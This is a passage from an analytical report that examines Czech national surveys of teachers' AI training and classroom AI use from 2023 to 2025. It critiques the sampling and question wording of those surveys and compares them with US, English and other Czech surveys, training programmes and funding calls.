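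Teachers at 838 schools answered, 15% of those the NPI approached (14% of basic schools and gymnasiums and 20% of vocational schools). At the other 4,802 schools, either the leader did not forward the questionnaire or no teacher filled it in.

The school leaders who forwarded the questionnaire and the teachers who filled it in were probably more interested in digital technology than their colleagues. A leader who has just paid for an AI workshop has more reason to forward a questionnaire about digital education, and a teacher who enjoyed the workshop has more reason to answer it. The survey therefore probably overstates the shares of Czech teachers who have taken AI training or use AI. It could overstate or understate the need for training, because enthusiasts may want to learn more or may feel they know enough.

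The vocational teachers who responded the previous year give some idea of who answers these surveys. The teachers' edition of *Připravenost škol na rozvoj digitálních kompetencí* reports that 81% of them worked at schools that received support from the NPI. Eight percent were also deputy heads and 6% coordinated their school's digital technology, so a few may have organised the training they reported attending.

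Teachers from the same school tend to give similar answers on training because they had access to the same workshop. Six replies from one school therefore carry less information than six from different schools. In 2024, one vocational school supplied 45 of the 453 replies, and 36 of the 82 schools supplied one each. If the 4,997 teachers in 2025 were a random sample, a figure such as 69% would be accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points. The real margin is wider because answers within a school are similar, even before allowing for the schools that did not take part.

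Many teachers also seem to have stopped partway through the survey. NPI ČR reports that 83% of teachers felt a need to learn about digital trends and that 634 did not. If those 634 are the remaining 17%, only about 3,700 people answered that question.

### Who had taken AI training

In 2025, 69% of teachers had taken training in using AI in teaching. Of these, 73% had attended a course their own school organised, 29% had trained with another provider and 20% with the National Pedagogical Institute. These shares add up to 122% because some teachers had used more than one kind of provider. About half of all teachers (73% of 69%) had taken school-run training, and another 19% had trained only elsewhere. Teachers who had trained with another provider and remembered its name most often mentioned the Labour Office, regional education centres and AI dětem.

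The NPI's 20% comes to about 14% of all teachers. This may be too low, because teachers who attended an NPI workshop in their staffroom might remember it as the school's course.

If the teachers' schools resembled those of the leaders, 82% of whom had organised training, then about six in ten teachers at schools that organised training attended it, and at least 13% of all teachers had taken no AI training from anyone although their school had organised some. The survey's published figures don't show why. Some workshops may have been open only to part of the staff, and some teachers may have been ill or joined the school later.

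Keményová wrote that more than two thirds of teachers in the Czech Republic are already learning about AI. This again applies volunteers' answers to the whole country. It also makes the training sound current, but the 69% includes any teacher who attended one workshop in 2023 and nothing since.

### Did the same people keep attending?

In 2024, about 64% of teachers had taken AI training (65% at basic schools and gymnasiums, 63% at vocational schools), according to NPI ČR's comparison of leaders and teachers. A year later, the share of schools that had organised training had risen by about 26 percentage points, but the share of teachers who had taken any had risen by only five. NPI ČR describes the share of teachers as two thirds in both years and suggests that the same teachers keep attending and merely deepen their knowledge. It also attributes the similar figures to teachers' willingness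 to attend, which it considers almost unchanged.

The actual growth was probably larger than five points. In 2024 the NPI put the question only to teachers who had already come across AI, which excluded about one in ten. Someone who has never come across AI can't have taken a course on it, so only about 57% of all teachers had AI training that year. If the 69% for 2025 refers to all teachers, the share rose by 12 points. If the NPI again left out those who had never come across AI, the rise among all teachers was probably about nine points, because by then there were far fewer of them. (This assumes that they made up the same proportion of non-users as in 2024.)

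Growth of nine or twelve points is still well below the 26 points for schools, which leaves part of the gap unexplained. The NPI asked, at least in its 2024 wording, whether teachers had ever taken part in any training, so a teacher with ten courses counts the same as a teacher with one. The share would have stayed flat whether the same teachers had taken more courses since 2024 or none at all. To distinguish these cases, the NPI would need to know how many courses each teacher had taken in the past year.

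The much larger sample may also have hidden some of the growth, because when more teachers at a school answer, the additional ones are likely to be less interested in the subject than those who would have answered anyway. In 2024 the NPI had usable replies from 1,449 teachers at about 360 schools, or four per school. In 2025 it had replies from more than three times as many teachers, or six per school. An NPI presentation gives about 1,900 teachers for 2024, but that number includes people who only opened the questionnaire. Even by that count, the 2025 sample was more than two and a half times as large.

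The share of vocational teachers who did not know when their school had started teaching from the revised programme rose from 16% to 28%. This rise fits this explanation, and NPI ČR names the higher response among teachers as a possible reason for it. However, 95% of teachers in 2025 were familiar with their school's programme, about five points more than in 2024, which does not fit the explanation.

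The overall figure would still be 69% with only a modest difference between the old and new respondents. For example, if teachers like those who answered in 2024 made up 29% of the 2025 sample, and 80% of them had taken AI training by then, the share among everyone else would need to be about 65%. The mix of school types can't have had much effect, because vocational teachers made up about three in ten respondents in both years.

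The NPI's explanation may still be partly right. A school's first workshop doesn't raise the share of trained teachers if those who attend have already taken a webinar elsewhere. But the survey has no direct evidence of this, and attendance also depends on whom a school invites and when, which has little to do with anyone's willingness.

### The 68% who felt a need for training

The NPI asked teachers which areas of digital education they felt they needed to learn more about. AI came first, chosen by 68% of all teachers and three quarters of gymnasium teachers. The second most common choice was using digital technology to support pupils with different needs at basic schools, and preparing and adapting teaching materials at gymnasiums and vocational schools. Teachers who chose AI were not committing to attend any training, and the 68% includes both those who wanted a first introduction and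 those who already used chatbots every day.

The 68% may be a share of all the teachers who answered or of only some of them. The 634 who felt no need to learn about digital trends explained why, and the NPI may then have asked only the others about particular areas. In that case, about 56% of all who answered felt a need for AI training. The NPI describes the 68% as a share of "teachers asked", which could mean either group.

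A third of the 634 thought their skills were already good enough. Others said digital technology had little relevance to their subject or their pupils' age (15%), or mentioned their own age and approaching retirement (14%). About one in nine rejected digitalisation in schools altogether and felt overwhelmed by technology.

If both figures refer to all teachers, at least 37% had taken AI training and still felt a need for more, since 69% and 68% add up to 137%. If 56% is used instead of 68%, the minimum is 25%. Teachers may want more training because a two-hour workshop can show them how to write a prompt without settling how to mark an essay that a pupil wrote with a chatbot. The tools also change, and teachers who have tried them may have a better idea of what they still need to learn.

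Some training had also been too remote from lessons. One vocational teacher complained to the NPI in 2024 that nobody at the school's digital literacy course explained how to use any of it in teaching. That year, the support teachers most often wanted from the NPI was a chance to try out practical things for their lessons. According to NPI ČR, 70% of teachers at basic schools and gymnasiums chose this, as did 65% at vocational schools.

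In 2025 teachers ranked webinars first and joint training for several colleagues from one school second, as their leaders did. They preferred one-day courses in person to the online version, and interviews with experts to individual mentoring. Their low ranking of mentoring seems to conflict with their written requests for individual consultations. But the written question was optional, and perhaps the teachers who answered it were those with a specific problem to solve.

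When the NPI asked about digital trends in general, 77% of teachers said they had enough opportunities to learn, 18% said they did not and 4% had never needed any. Even if everyone in the 18% also felt a need for AI training, at least half of all teachers felt that need without reporting a lack of opportunities (or 38%, if the 68% has the narrower base). These teachers might therefore benefit less from more courses of the same kind than from time to attend or a course closer to their subject.

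Satisfaction with the opportunities rose with experience, from 71% among the newest teachers to 84% among those with more than 30 years in the profession. NPI ČR suggests this may be because experienced teachers receive more offers or have already taken enough courses, while newer ones feel more pressure to keep up or have not had time to attend any.

### Teachers' own use of AI

The share of teachers who use AI, at work or privately, rose from 29% in 2023 to 54% in 2024 and about 83% in 2025. The 2023 figure covers only basic schools and gymnasiums, but adding vocational schools in 2024 made little difference, since 55% of their teachers used AI that year, compared with 53% at the other schools. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of teachers at basic schools and gymnasiums who had never come across AI fell from 32% to 11%, according to the comparison of survey waves on digitalizace.rvp.cz.

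Among teachers at schools that took part in both years, the share using AI rose from 23% in 2023 to 52% in 2024, so the overall rise does not seem to come from a change in which schools answered. The groups were small (77 teachers in 2023 and 184 in 2024), but a 29-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In 2025, 32% of teachers who used AI described their use as regular, 48% as occasional and 20% as rare. Regular users made up about 27% of all teachers. Teachers with up to ten years' experience used AI most regularly. In 2024, 67% of vocational teachers in this group used AI, compared with 39% of those who had taught for more than 30 years. That year, 83% of informatics teachers used AI, a level that teachers as a whole reached in 2025.

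The most widely quoted figures on use are that, among teachers who use AI, 80% prepare lessons with it and 54% use it during lessons. Keményová presented these as shares of all teachers, an easy mistake to make because NPI ČR's summary refers to AI users only as "they". Since 83% of teachers use AI, about 66% of all teachers prepare lessons with it. NPI ČR itself calculated that 44% of all teachers use it during lessons.

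| At least once a month in 2025 | Share of AI users, 2025 | Share of all teachers, 2025 | Share of all teachers, 2024 | Share of teachers at basic schools and gymnasiums, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing lessons | 80% | about 66% | about 41% | 17% |
| Private life | 74% | about 61% | about 36% | 21% |
| During lessons | 54% | 44% | about 19% | 9% |

The correction matters most for the trend, because the published figures for basic schools and gymnasiums in earlier years were shares of all teachers. Comparing the 54% with the 17% of teachers at these schools who had used AI in lessons in 2024 would suggest that this use more than tripled in a year. Across all school types and with the same base, it more than doubled, from about 19% to 44%.

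The NPI considers the comparison only indicative because it changed the question in 2025. Before then, teachers ticked the ways they used AI. In 2025 they stated how often they used it in each area, and the published figures count those who used it at least once a month. This threshold lowers the figures by leaving out occasional users who would have ticked the old answer. But considering each area separately may have raised them by reminding teachers of uses they would not otherwise have mentioned. The survey results are not enough to determine which effect was stronger.

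AI use grew by 29 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, while training grew by at most 12, so many of the new users must have started without a new course. Some had taken a course earlier but had not started using AI then. In 2024, half of the vocational teachers who had come across AI but did not use it had already attended training, compared with 71% of AI users.

Teachers who used AI in lessons mostly demonstrated it to pupils. At least half of those who used it in lessons every month showed pupils how to phrase questions, how to study with AI on their own, or how to generate text and images. Among teachers who set homework, 69% never used AI to correct it. This share ranged from 54% at vocational schools to 76% at basic schools.

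### What pupils may do

In 2025, 55% of teachers allowed pupils to use AI in lessons at least sometimes. The share was 43% at basic schools and 73% at gymnasiums and vocational schools. Besides pupils' low age, the main reasons teachers gave for not allowing it were that they wanted to encourage independent thinking or saw no need for AI. Some mentioned a ban on phones, too few tablets or no internet, and others said they did not know enough about AI.

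The share of teachers who allowed pupils to use AI appeared to rise by eight percentage points from 2024 at gymnasiums and vocational schools and to fall by four at basic schools. The fall may be due to chance, because about 600 basic-school teachers probably answered in 2024, and a sample of that size could produce a four-point difference by chance alone. The NPI may also have changed which teachers it asked. In 2024 it asked vocational teachers about pupils' use only if they had come across AI. If it did the same at basic schools and dropped the condition in 2025, the share of all respondents who allowed AI would have risen from about 41% to 43% at basic schools, and by about 15 points instead of eight at vocational schools.

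Among vocational teachers in 2024, 78% of those who used AI themselves let pupils work with it at least sometimes, compared with 44% of those who did not. Of the vocational teachers who allowed it, just over half discussed the ethics and practicalities of AI with their pupils, 43% told them how to use it effectively, and a fifth did nothing in particular when pupils used it. About two thirds of that last group did not use AI themselves.

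By 2025 the most common activity for pupils was asking a chatbot questions and judging its answers critically. Two fifths of teachers let pupils use AI to look for ideas for creative work. Rules were clearer for lessons than for homework. Among teachers who had come across AI and set homework, a tenth had not dealt with pupils' use of AI in lessons, and a quarter had not dealt with its use in homework, where they can't see how a pupil produced the text.

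The NPI recommended starting AI teaching in the fifth or sixth grade, based on two curves. One shows the share of teachers who thought it was time to start by a given grade, and the other shows the share who thought it was not yet too late. 60% thought the time had come by the fifth grade and 83% by the sixth, but only 48% thought the sixth grade was not yet too late. The recommendation is therefore a compromise between earlier and later starts.

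In 2025, 69% of teachers thought it was up to schools to teach pupils to work with AI safely, and 22% thought it was up to families.

### Obstacles and effects on teaching

The most common obstacle to using AI in lessons more often or more effectively was unclear grading of work made with AI, which 40% of teachers named. Far fewer mentioned the time it takes to fit AI into lessons (18%) or worried that using it is cheating (16%). Another 39% said they faced no obstacles.

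The problem with grading is understandable at schools where each teacher sets the rules. One teacher may give full marks to an essay that a pupil planned with a chatbot, while a colleague fails a similar one. Neither has broken a rule, but the pupils have good reason to complain. A workshop on writing prompts would not help with this, but an agreement among the teachers of a subject might, and it would cost little.

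Practice seems to help only after a while. Of the teachers who used AI in lessons about once a month, 20% saw no obstacle, compared with 41% of weekly users and 46% of those who used it more often. Perhaps the monthly users had run into the grading problem but not yet solved it. Frequent users may also be people who never saw much of a problem.

Teachers who did not use AI in lessons at all most often said they felt no need for it, because they had methods that worked or rejected AI on principle. They also mentioned their pupils' age, lack of time, their own lack of knowledge and the unreliability of AI.

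Even among teachers who used AI in lessons at least monthly, more than two fifths could not judge whether it affected the quality of teaching. About a quarter thought it raised the quality, another quarter saw no difference and 7% thought it lowered it. About 11% of all teachers both used AI in lessons regularly and thought it improved them. These teachers most often mentioned more varied lessons and more interested pupils, and they also valued faster preparation. Much of the benefit they described therefore came from preparation, which does not require pupils to use AI.

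NPI ČR sees little change from 2024, when 28% of teachers at basic schools and gymnasiums and 33% at vocational schools reported a positive effect. The comparison is weak, at least for vocational schools. In 2024, NPI ČR asked vocational teachers who let pupils use AI, whether or not they used it themselves, and they could answer that quality rises, stays the same or falls, or choose "other". Almost half chose "stays the same". Some of them may not have known, and the 2025 survey let teachers give that answer.

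The 7% probably understates how many teachers had a bad experience with AI in lessons, because it covers only monthly users and leaves out those who tried it and stopped after it went badly.

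## Other surveys of AI in schools

Findings from surveys by universities, unions and research institutes mostly match the NPI's: teachers took up AI quickly and school rules lagged behind. These surveys are less useful for checking the NPI's 91% figure, because the two Czech university surveys covered teachers rather than school leaders, and the foreign ones covered training or policies, while Czech heads could also count other kinds of help as support.

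### The starting point in 2023

Kopecký's survey of 2,175 teachers covers AI in Czech schools about half a year after ChatGPT appeared. Researchers at Palacký University in Olomouc ran it with the education division of Microsoft's Czech branch, according to the university's full report, *České školy a umělá inteligence* (2023). They emailed all basic and secondary schools three times between 25 April and 30 June 2023. They wrote to individual teachers as well as heads, so teachers could answer even if their head ignored the survey. The NPI's method did not allow this. About 85% of the respondents taught at basic schools.

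In this survey, 62% of teachers did not use ChatGPT or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, in their teaching. Many of them had tried one, since only 39% had no experience with either. The other 38% gave answers that also included planning lessons and preparing tests, so not all of them used chatbots in front of pupils. When the researchers asked about preparation and lessons separately, 28% of teachers used generative AI to prepare and 16% used it in class.

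The NPI found less AI use that autumn, with 17% of teachers at basic schools and gymnasiums preparing lessons with AI and 9% using it in class. Use is very unlikely to have fallen over the summer. A questionnaire about AI probably attracts more AI users than one about digital education in general, and the wording of the questions also differed between the two surveys. Gaps of about ten percentage points between surveys can therefore arise without any change in schools.

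At that point, only 13% of teachers had attended a course on using AI at school, which fits the NPI's finding that 19% of basic schools and gymnasiums had organised training by the autumn.

### Teachers with training

*Is AI Inevitable?* (2026), a study from Charles University in Prague and the University of Ostrava, repeated some of the Palacký questions between 2 March and 8 May 2025. By then 69% of teachers had taken at least one course or workshop on AI. The NPI found the same percentage a few months later.

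The exact match is partly luck. The study had 317 respondents, and even a random sample of that size would be accurate only to about five percentage points. The researchers recruited them through university networks, social media groups and schools that work with the faculties. Three fifths taught in the upper years of a gymnasium, and many of these also taught in the lower years. Only 28% taught in the upper grades of a basic school. The rise from 13% to 69% therefore comes from comparing mostly basic-school teachers in 2023 with mostly gymnasium teachers in 2025. The difference in schools can't explain the whole rise, but the size of the rise is unreliable.

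The researchers also recorded who had trained more than once, which the NPI's figures don't show. They put this group at 28%, but don't make clear whether that is a share of all teachers or only of trained ones, in which case it would be 19% of all teachers. Either way, most trained teachers had been to only one session. This makes it less likely that repeat attendance, which the NPI suggested as an explanation, is the main reason the share of trained teachers grew so slowly.

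Trained and untrained teachers held similar views on AI. The only significant difference was that trained teachers were slightly less afraid of it, averaging 2.3 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. Teachers who feared AI less may have been more willing to sign up for training.

When the researchers asked what support would help, 81% of teachers chose demonstrations of AI in teaching, 70% free access to paid tools and 44% consultations with colleagues who already worked with AI. Of these three, schools were least likely to provide paid tools. Only 9% of schools in the NPI's survey had bought licences for their teachers.

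*More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (Heubeck, 2026) reports several national surveys of American teachers by the EdWeek Research Center, part of the newspaper Education Week. Almost 60% of teachers had received no AI training in October 2024, 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 42% the following winter. In the autumn of 2025, half of American teachers therefore had at least some AI training, compared with 69% of the Czech teachers who answered the NPI's survey at about the same time. The NPI's respondents were volunteers, so the comparison is rough and the real gap may be smaller than 19 points.

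In the American survey that autumn, 14% of teachers had attended several training sessions and 5% received ongoing training. The combined 19% is at the lower end of the 19% to 28% of Czech teachers who had trained more than once. By winter, the combined American share had risen to 31%.

The EdWeek Research Center also asked 651 teachers in February and March 2026 how eager they were to learn about integrating AI into their teaching. Thirteen percent were not eager at all and 24% were only slightly eager, which leaves up to 63% who were more eager. That is close to the 68% of Czech teachers who felt a need for AI training, although teachers can feel they need training without being eager for it.

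(Scio, a Czech education company, took a broader approach in AI Kompas, a Czech-Slovak study from 2025 that also covered pupils and parents. The Slovak town of Komárno later reused its questionnaire for teachers, and Komárom város, in *AI KOMPAS*, published the answers of 228 teachers at six basic schools in 2025/2026. Of these, 65% had learned about AI from the internet, 42% from further training, 34% from colleagues and 11% from methodological guides. One Slovak town can't confirm or refute a Czech figure. Still, the 11% is a reminder that the 43% of Czech schools that handed out written materials may not have had many readers.)

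### Support from the school

The closest outside check on the 91% is the Charles University and Ostrava study, in which 80% of teachers agreed that their school's leadership supported AI education for teachers. Agreement was stronger among teachers in upper secondary schools than among those in the upper grades of basic schools, so a sample with more basic-school teachers would probably have produced a lower figure. The 80% is still compatible with the NPI's findings, because if about eight in ten schools had organised training, a similar share of teachers would probably feel that their leaders supported it.

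*Is AI Inevitable?* reports that this support grew from 22.5% in 2023 to 80% in 2025, but this growth is much weaker evidence because the two surveys used statements that measure different things. The 2023 statement was that the head supported the active use of AI at school, and a head can pay for a workshop without wanting everyone to use chatbots. In 2023, 51% of teachers neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement and 27% disagreed, according to *Česká škola & umělá inteligence*, Univerzita Palackého v Olomouci's slides on that year's survey. The low starting figure therefore does not mean that most heads were against AI. Many had perhaps not said anything on the subject yet.

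The study's comparison of figures on cheating has the same problem. The researchers compare the 48% of teachers who agreed in 2025 that pupils use AI to cheat with 34% in 2023, but the 34% were teachers who knew of actual cases. In 2023, 47% agreed with a similar statement about cheating, so opinion hardly changed. The share who knew of actual cases did rise, from 34% to 45%.

The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago presents a national US survey of more than 1,200 school principals which, like the NPI's survey, counts schools. By 2025, teachers used generative AI in 90% of the schools, but only 64% of schools had offered any AI training. The 64% should be compared with the 82% of Czech schools that organised training, rather than the 91% that gave any support.

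Czech schools therefore appear to be 18 points ahead, but the difference depends on the schools that did not answer the NPI. If 59% of them had organised training, the national share would also be 64%. Their share would then be 23 points lower than that of the schools that answered, which is a large gap but a possible one for schools that ignored a survey on digital education.

RAND, an American research institute, surveys school districts, the local bodies that run public schools. According to K-12 Dive, the share of districts that trained teachers on AI rose from 23% in 2023 to 48% in 2024. The share was 67% among low-poverty districts and 39% among high-poverty ones. *More districts eye AI training for teachers* (eSchool News, 2025) reports that about 200 districts responded in autumn 2023 and 300 in autumn 2024. These samples are nationally representative, unlike the NPI's volunteers,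 but small.

The 48% includes any district that gave at least some training, so, like the NPI's figure, it does not measure training quality. Melissa Kay Diliberti, one of the RAND researchers, told Education Week (2025) that the quality and content of the training could vary between districts.

Another 26% of districts planned to start training by the end of the school year 2024/2025, according to MeriTalk SLG's *Half of US School Districts Trained on AI in 2024*. If they all did, about three quarters of districts would have trained teachers by the autumn of 2025. But districts had fallen short of such plans before. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) found that 60% expected to have trained teachers by the middle of 2024. Only 48% had done so by that autumn. Czech school leaders' plans from 2023 were much closer to the support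 that schools reported a year later.

### School rules

In a 2023 survey by Univerzita Palackého v Olomouci, the share of Czech teachers who reported school rules on AI depended heavily on the wording of the question. Asked directly about AI in general, 70% said their school did not regulate it and 9.7% said its internal rules covered it. The remaining fifth may not have known. The same teachers also chose from a list of ways their school dealt with the safety and ethics of ChatGPT and Bing Chat, and only 60 of them (2.8%) ticked that it had rules.

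American principals reported that guidance and policies on AI spread quickly from a similarly low level. Kaufman, Woo and colleagues found in *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* that 18% of principals had guidance on AI from their school or district in the 2023/2024 school year. By spring 2025, 45% reported a policy on its use, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026). Just under a third of Czech school leaders had school-wide rules in autumn 2025. However, American principals could also count district policies, which made it easier for them to answer yes.

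*State of education* reports on an online survey that the National Education Union ran among its members from 5 to 16 February 2026. Roughly 10,000 teachers at state schools in England responded, and the union weighted their answers to match the national workforce. Forty-nine percent said their school had no AI policy for either staff or students, 31% said it had one for both, and the rest said it had one for only one of the two groups.

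The union turned this into a headline about half of schools, but 49% is a share of teachers. Large schools have more teachers and so more weight in the result. A teacher may also report no policy because nobody has mentioned the one on the school's website. (The 70% from the Palacký survey is likewise a share of teachers, although the Czech researchers also described it as a share of schools.)

The share of teachers in England who used AI in their work rose from 53% in 2025 to 76% in 2026, while the share who reported no AI policy for students stayed at two thirds. In the NPI's survey too, school-wide rules had spread far more slowly than AI use. The English and Czech results are more alike in this trend than in their percentages.

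### Schools, districts and teachers

It is tempting to put all these results in one list and see who comes first. The table shows why that would mislead.

| Survey | Date | Each answer stands for | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPI ČR | August–September 2025 | a Czech school | gave any support with AI | 91% |
| Becker Friedman Institute | 2025 | a US school | offered any AI training | 64% |
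| RAND, in K-12 Dive | autumn 2024 | a US school district | trained teachers on AI | 48% |
| EdWeek Research Center, in Heubeck | autumn 2025 | a US teacher | had some AI training | 50% |
| National Education Union | February 2026 | a teacher in England | reported no AI policy | 49% |

The last three results are almost identical but measure different things. One measures how many teachers lack something, so a higher number is worse.

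Surveys of teacher training can report different but correct figures depending on whether they count districts, schools or teachers. For example, a district might have one secondary school with 80 teachers and four primary schools with ten teachers each. If the secondary school trained 30 of its teachers and nobody else in the district took a course, the share with training would be 100% in a survey of districts, 20% in a survey of schools and 25% in a survey of teachers.

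A district or school counts as having provided AI training once it has trained a few people, so the share of districts or schools is usually higher than the share of teachers trained. In the United States in autumn 2024, the shares were 48% of districts and a little over 40% of teachers. In Czechia in 2025, they were 82% of schools and 69% of teachers. The share of teachers can also be the higher one, because teachers find courses on their own. At Czech basic schools and gymnasiums in 2024, the share of teachers who had taken AI training was higher than the share of leaders who had organised it.

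### How much teachers use AI

Differences in how surveys ask about use also make results hard to compare, even within one country. Teacher Tapp, a company that sends teachers in England three questions a day through an app, asked between 8,000 and 10,000 of them about AI in November and December 2025. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports that 12% had never used it for schoolwork. Two months later, 24% of the union's respondents did not use it. Teacher Tapp may have counted anyone who had ever tried AI, while the union asked what teachers now use it for, which would explain the gap.

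Most teachers in the Teacher Tapp survey used AI for schoolwork every week. In the NPI's survey, about 27% of all teachers called themselves regular users, but teachers decided for themselves what "regular" meant.

Teacher Tapp also asked whether teachers had used AI to plan their most recent lesson, which would be worth asking in a Czech survey. Only 14% had, and nearly all of these had used it for part of the planning. Yet 54% of those who had used AI for schoolwork listed lesson planning among their uses, a figure that can include teachers who rarely plan with AI. The same is true of the NPI's figure of about 66% of Czech teachers who prepare lessons with AI at least once a month, which includes any teacher who gives 80 lessons a month and plans one of them with a chatbot.

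Czech teachers seem much more likely than English teachers to use AI during lessons. Eleven percent of English teachers who had used AI for schoolwork used it to deliver lessons, whereas 54% of Czech AI users used it in class at least monthly. Some of this difference may be real, but Czech teachers often used AI in class to show pupils how it works, and English teachers might not count that as delivering a lesson.

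The smaller surveys are closer to the NPI's results. In the Charles University and Ostrava study, 79% of teachers used AI for preparation and 60% used it in teaching at least occasionally. These shares are higher than the NPI's 66% and 44%, as one would expect from a survey that included many gymnasium teachers and did not require monthly use. In Komárno, 69% of teachers used AI for work outside lessons at least once a month and 39% used it in lessons.

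In the United States, the share of English, maths and science teachers who used AI for planning or teaching rose from 25% in the 2023/2024 school year to 53% in spring 2025, according to Kaufman and colleagues and Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). The share of Czech teachers using AI rose about as steeply, from 54% in 2024 to 83% in 2025. It started higher partly because the NPI also counted teachers who used AI only in private.

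None of the Czech surveys whose figures are cited here used a random sample of teachers. The OECD's international teacher survey, TALIS, did in 2024, so it is a better benchmark for that year, but it was conducted too early to test the NPI's results for 2025.

### What the public wants from schools

The Czech public is more worried about AI in education than teachers are. The polling agency NMS surveyed about a thousand adults online in late August and early September 2026, and Respekt's *Polovina Čechů se bojí, že umělá inteligence sníží kvalitu vzdělávání* reported the results on 9 November. Almost half expected AI to harm the quality of education, while 30% expected it to help. Even so, 61% wanted schools to teach pupils to work with AI.

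These answers are compatible, because someone who thinks AI will make children lazy has a good reason to want a teacher to show children how to use it sensibly. Most teachers in the NPI's survey also thought schools should teach this.

NMS used a representative sample of adults, so its figures represent adults better than the NPI's figures represent schools. But most adults do not work in a school, and many have no children in one. The poll measures what people expect from AI in education, not whether teachers get enough help with AI.

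People were much less willing to let AI take over teachers' work. Only 13% wanted it to mark tests. In England, 7% of the union's respondents used it for marking.

Among the youngest adults, 36% would not include AI in teaching, while 67% of millennials wanted schools to teach it. Lucie Režná of NMS suggested that young people may think they can learn to use AI without school, and that schools may have put them off by still mostly viewing AI negatively or banning it completely. The second explanation fits badly with the NPI's survey, which found that hardly any schools banned AI, although individual teachers could still forbid it in their lessons. But many of the young adults polled had left school before chatbots became common, so their teachers would not have been banning them.

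## What the training consists of and whether it changes teaching

AI training for Czech teachers has mostly been short and voluntary. The NPI offered it free through two projects that ended in early 2026, and the education ministry has since offered grants with stricter conditions for longer training. There is much less evidence on whether training changes lessons than on how many teachers attend it.

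### Courses and webinars

AIDIG, the smaller of the NPI's two digital projects, was set up partly in response to generative AI. According to NPI ČR's *AIDIG project*, schools could choose from free webinars, training courses and workshops for school teams. MŠMT reports that the programme also covered topics such as disinformation, cybersecurity, digital wellbeing, school leadership and financial literacy, and included courses for kindergarten teachers on digital teaching aids. Only part of the project's 44 million crowns can therefore have paid for AI training.

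The larger project, DIGI, mainly helped schools with the 2021 curriculum revision. Its introductory webinar on generative AI was the only AI course among the ten that most schools attended. Most of the others explained the revised curriculum or the new informatics.

DIGI's attendance figures give an idea of how long such training lasts. In the three and a half years to the end of June 2025, the average participant spent about nine and a half hours in DIGI courses on all digital topics combined. Workshops for a whole teaching staff took up the most time, almost 90 hours per school, but this seems to be the sum of everyone's hours, which would be about three hours each for a staff of 30. According to NPI ČR, only 751 schools had such a workshop, and 1,451 had consultations, which averaged less than five hours per school.

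In a few hours, teachers can try out a chatbot and see what it gets wrong, but a school's staff probably can't also rework homework, agree on grading and decide which data may go into which tool. *Digitální pedagogický leadership*, NPI ČR's handbook for organisations that train school heads, recommends a long-term system of teacher training, with mentoring and colleagues learning from each other, instead of one-off seminars.

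The course in that handbook covers AI in three places. Heads discuss it first as a trend when they write a digital vision for their school, then as a help for teachers and a risk for pupils, and finally as a way to analyse data about the school. They are supposed to leave with, among other things, rules for working safely with AI. They also rate their school on a four-step scale, from not using AI at all to integrating it into both teaching and management. The NPI recommends that heads attend with a colleague, such as the person who leads the school's digital work, to connect the strategic and practical sides of the school's development.

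Schools can also turn to organisations other than the NPI, such as the non-profit AI dětem. Its co-founder, Eva Nečasová, told Keményová that some schools go beyond rules and safe use and look at children's wellbeing, the use of AI in assessment, or "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and having AI write it.

Teachers will soon need more than an introduction to chatbots, because the larger curriculum reform for basic schools brings AI into ordinary subjects. In history, for example, pupils should be able to explain how historians' accounts of the past differ from those in films, books and new media, including AI-generated material. A history teacher preparing that lesson needs examples of plausible but wrong depictions of the past, which a general webinar on writing prompts is unlikely to provide.

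### Guides and recommendations

The NPI's expert group on AI, formed in spring 2023, wanted to prevent schools from ignoring or banning AI tools simply because they were unfamiliar. It advised teachers to learn about AI themselves and to teach pupils to ask good questions, look for mistakes, check sources and take responsibility for what they produce with AI.

A year later, MŠMT's *Návody pro učitele, jak na umělou inteligenci ve škole* (2024) announced more practical advice from the NPI in three sets of questions and answers, on AI as a teacher's assistant, AI and the law, and AI in lessons. They came out just before the 2024/2025 school year, so schools had a year to pass them on before the 2025 survey.

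The two-page sheet on AI as an assistant (November 2025 version, digitalizace.rvp.cz) suggests that teachers tell a chatbot their role, their pupils' level, the aims of the lesson and the form of teaching. The chatbot can then make a test from a text, a video or a photograph of a page, and adjust the difficulty for different pupils. The sheet advises teachers to upload only public materials with an open licence, which rules out most textbooks. For class meetings, it suggests asking the chatbot to act, for example, as a careers adviser or an expert on relationships in the class.

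This is useful for a beginner, and a teacher can try most of it the same afternoon. But the sheet covers the teacher's own work and does not explain how to grade an essay a pupil wrote with AI, which was the obstacle teachers named most often in the survey.

The NPI advises using AI under a school licence, within Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace. This helps protect personal data and spares teachers from learning a new system. The main disadvantage is cost. One of the eight schools the NPI studied in 2025 could not afford Microsoft 365 licences and had to find workarounds. The advice is correct but hard for such a school to follow, and a free public chatbot is the obvious substitute.

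### How many teachers the NPI has reached

The NPI has trained almost 15,000 teachers in AI over three years, fewer than three for each of the 5,640 schools it approached for the survey. Czech basic and secondary schools employ well over 100,000 teachers, so the NPI has reached at most about one in seven. At 5,000 a year, it would need at least 20 years to train everyone once.

About 14% of the teachers who answered the survey had taken AI training with the NPI, which also suggests a share of one in seven. The match is only approximate, because the survey took place almost a year before the NPI gave its total and its respondents were probably keener on training than their colleagues. The 15,000 may also include kindergarten teachers, whom AIDIG trained but the survey did not cover.

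The NPI has therefore trained only a small share of the teachers who have had AI training, and schools have organised most of it. Its influence may be larger than that share, because it also writes guides and prepares lecturers whom others can use. But no national body has described the content or quality of the courses where teachers learned most of what they did about AI.

### Who pays now

The main successor to AIDIG and DIGI is MŠMT's *Poradím se s AI* (2026) (roughly "I'll ask AI for advice"), a call for grant applications that the ministry opened on 23 June 2026. It sets aside 300 million crowns, almost seven times AIDIG's budget. About 77% comes from the European Social Fund Plus, 13% from the Czech state budget and 10% from the applicants.

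Under DIGI and AIDIG, a teacher could sign up for a free course. To get funding now, an organisation has to propose a project worth between 2 and 15 million crowns, find at least five schools of at least two types to work with, and apply by 30 December 2026. Schools, universities, libraries, museums, non-profits and companies can apply, but training institutions that belong to the ministry cannot. This appears to exclude the NPI as an applicant, although it could still take part as a partner.

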